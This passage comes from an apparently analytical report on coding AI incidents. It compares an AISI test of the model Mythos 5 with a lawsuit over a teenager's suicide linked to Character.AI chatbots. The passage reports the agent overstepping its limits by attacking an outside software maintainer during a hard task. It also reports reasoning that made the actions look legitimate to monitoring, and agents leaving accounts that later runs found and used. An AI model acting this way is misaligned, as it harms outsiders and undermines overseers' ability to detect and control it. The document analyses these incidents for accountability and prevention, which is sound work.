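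If the maintainer had approved the code, other people would have installed it, adding a sixth step. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is now tightening its controls on internet access and checking that its tasks are solvable, which affects steps 1 and 2. It is also introducing live monitoring, which could stop step 4. Better training would have to target step 3.

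These protections aren't independent. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A failure at step 3 can therefore weaken the safeguard at step 4. A coder who filed the case under "misalignment" and "inadequate monitoring" would record both problems but not that the first made the second worse.

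The connections between runs also affect how many incidents are counted. One agent left behind public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. AISI stresses that its 19 cases were not separate incidents, but a database could reasonably list them as 1, 10 or 19 incidents.

### The death of a Character.AI user

Character.AI let people talk with companion chatbots, most of which other users had created. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google, which had just rehired both men. Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son died by suicide as a result of extensive and deeply intimate interactions with the chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). More lawsuits followed, several over the deaths of minors.

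Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write as free speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims go forward. The parties later settled, so no jury decided what had caused the death.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. It cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it had taken meaningful steps over the past year to improve its business.

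**By harm.** A boy died, which belongs under death or bodily injury in any list that has such a heading. Li and colleagues would also record that the affected party was a user, unlike the maintainer in AISI's test. The boy's family also suffered, which a coder could record as psychological harm to people who had not used the system.

Less obviously, a coder who sorts by harm also needs a view about the cause, though the question of who was at fault can wait. A death belongs on a list of harms from AI only if AI contributed to it. Garcia alleged that it did, and the settlement left this undecided. *Whose Risks Count?* has a workable rule, which is to include harm that someone alleges in a lawsuit. A database that waited for a court's finding would have no entry for this death.

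**By source.** Coders could defend at least four answers here, and each needs different evidence.

Product design is the source closest to the legal claims that survived. Judge Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. A coder who chose this source would want to know what the company offered to teenagers, which protections it had, and what its staff knew. If such harm were widespread enough to qualify for Critch and Russell's tree, the case would be "worse than expected" if the makers had foreseen no serious danger and "willful indifference" if they had.

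Model behavior is a different source, although the two are easy to confuse. Garcia's allegation about intimate interactions concerns both what the chatbots wrote and how the company had built the service. Shah and colleagues would again ask what information the system had. Under their broad definition, it would be misalignment if the chatbot made things worse when a user's messages contained clear signs of distress, and a mistake if there were no such signs. A coder would have to read the conversations to decide and, as Jiao and colleagues pointed out, might still be unable to trace the harm to a single message.

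Source-centered schemes have no category for the state of the person harmed, so user vulnerability fits badly in them. Li and colleagues' closest failure mode is improper use, but someone who talks at length with a companion chatbot is using it as its makers intended. It makes more sense to record vulnerability as a condition that increases the danger. That label doesn't settle whether the design was adequate, because a company that admits teenagers can expect some of them to be vulnerable.

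Commercial pressure is the most distant of the four. Harrison Dupré reports that investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Such a company has an obvious reason to want people to use its product more, but that doesn't show that the pressure shaped any particular decision. Investigators of the Uber crash found out why engineers had disabled the brake, and a coder would need similar evidence here. The case also wouldn't be structural under Shah and colleagues' definition if the company could have prevented the death by changing its own product.

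Since the case ended without findings, the most defensible entry is probably product design and model behavior, both marked "alleged". Vulnerability would go in a separate field for conditions, and commercial pressure would stay out until someone produced evidence of its influence.

Garcia's account starts with companion chatbots that a 14-year-old could use, continues through long and intimate conversations, and ends with his death. A pathway model could show design, model behavior and the boy's own situation as joint causes, without making anyone choose between them. But every arrow in the diagram is a causal claim. The parties disputed whether the conversations led to the death, and that arrow would look as certain as any other unless the author marked it as an allegation. Southern and colleagues describe a stricter rule for hospital coders, who leave codes unlinked when the causal link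 is unclear.

Even an uncertain pathway can help prevent harm. A company could check users' ages, limit very long conversations, and direct people who seem distressed to human help. These measures act at different points along the pathway, and a company can adopt all of them before anyone establishes which cause mattered most. A court has to answer that question when it divides responsibility between a company, its founders and Google.

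The same dispute arises with Chin's dimensions, because the same conversations could count as competent or incompetent depending on the product's purpose. If the purpose was to keep people talking, the product succeeded at something unwanted, which counts as competent. If it was to be good company for a lonely teenager, the product failed at something wanted, which counts as incompetent.

### Both events under three schemes

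An asterisk marks an editorial judgment that none of the cited sources makes.

| | Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Garcia's suit against Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | None, according to AISI; a near miss for the maintainer and the software's users* | Loss of life*; Garcia alleged the link to the chatbots |
| Source | Misalignment as the main cause*, test conditions as a second | Product design and model behavior, both as allegations* |
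| Pathway | Hard task with open internet → attack on outsiders → refusal by the maintainer* | Chatbots open to teenagers → long, intimate conversations → death (last link alleged)* |
| Where careful coders could differ | Whether pressure on the maintainer is already a harm; whether misalignment or the test setup comes first | Whether an alleged link is enough for an entry; whether design or model behavior comes first |

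AISI names both failures of alignment and its own test design as contributing causes, so only their ranking in the first column is this report's judgment. A coder at a testing institute might well reverse the ranking, since the institute can change its network right away but can't retrain the model. A coder at Anthropic would have reason to put misalignment first, because Anthropic can retrain the model.

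More evidence could narrow the coders' disagreement about the AISI case. Anthropic could examine whether its training rewarded finishing a task over staying within its limits, and AISI has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. Garcia's case is less likely to become clearer, because it settled before lawyers for both sides could present the conversations and the company's decisions to a jury.
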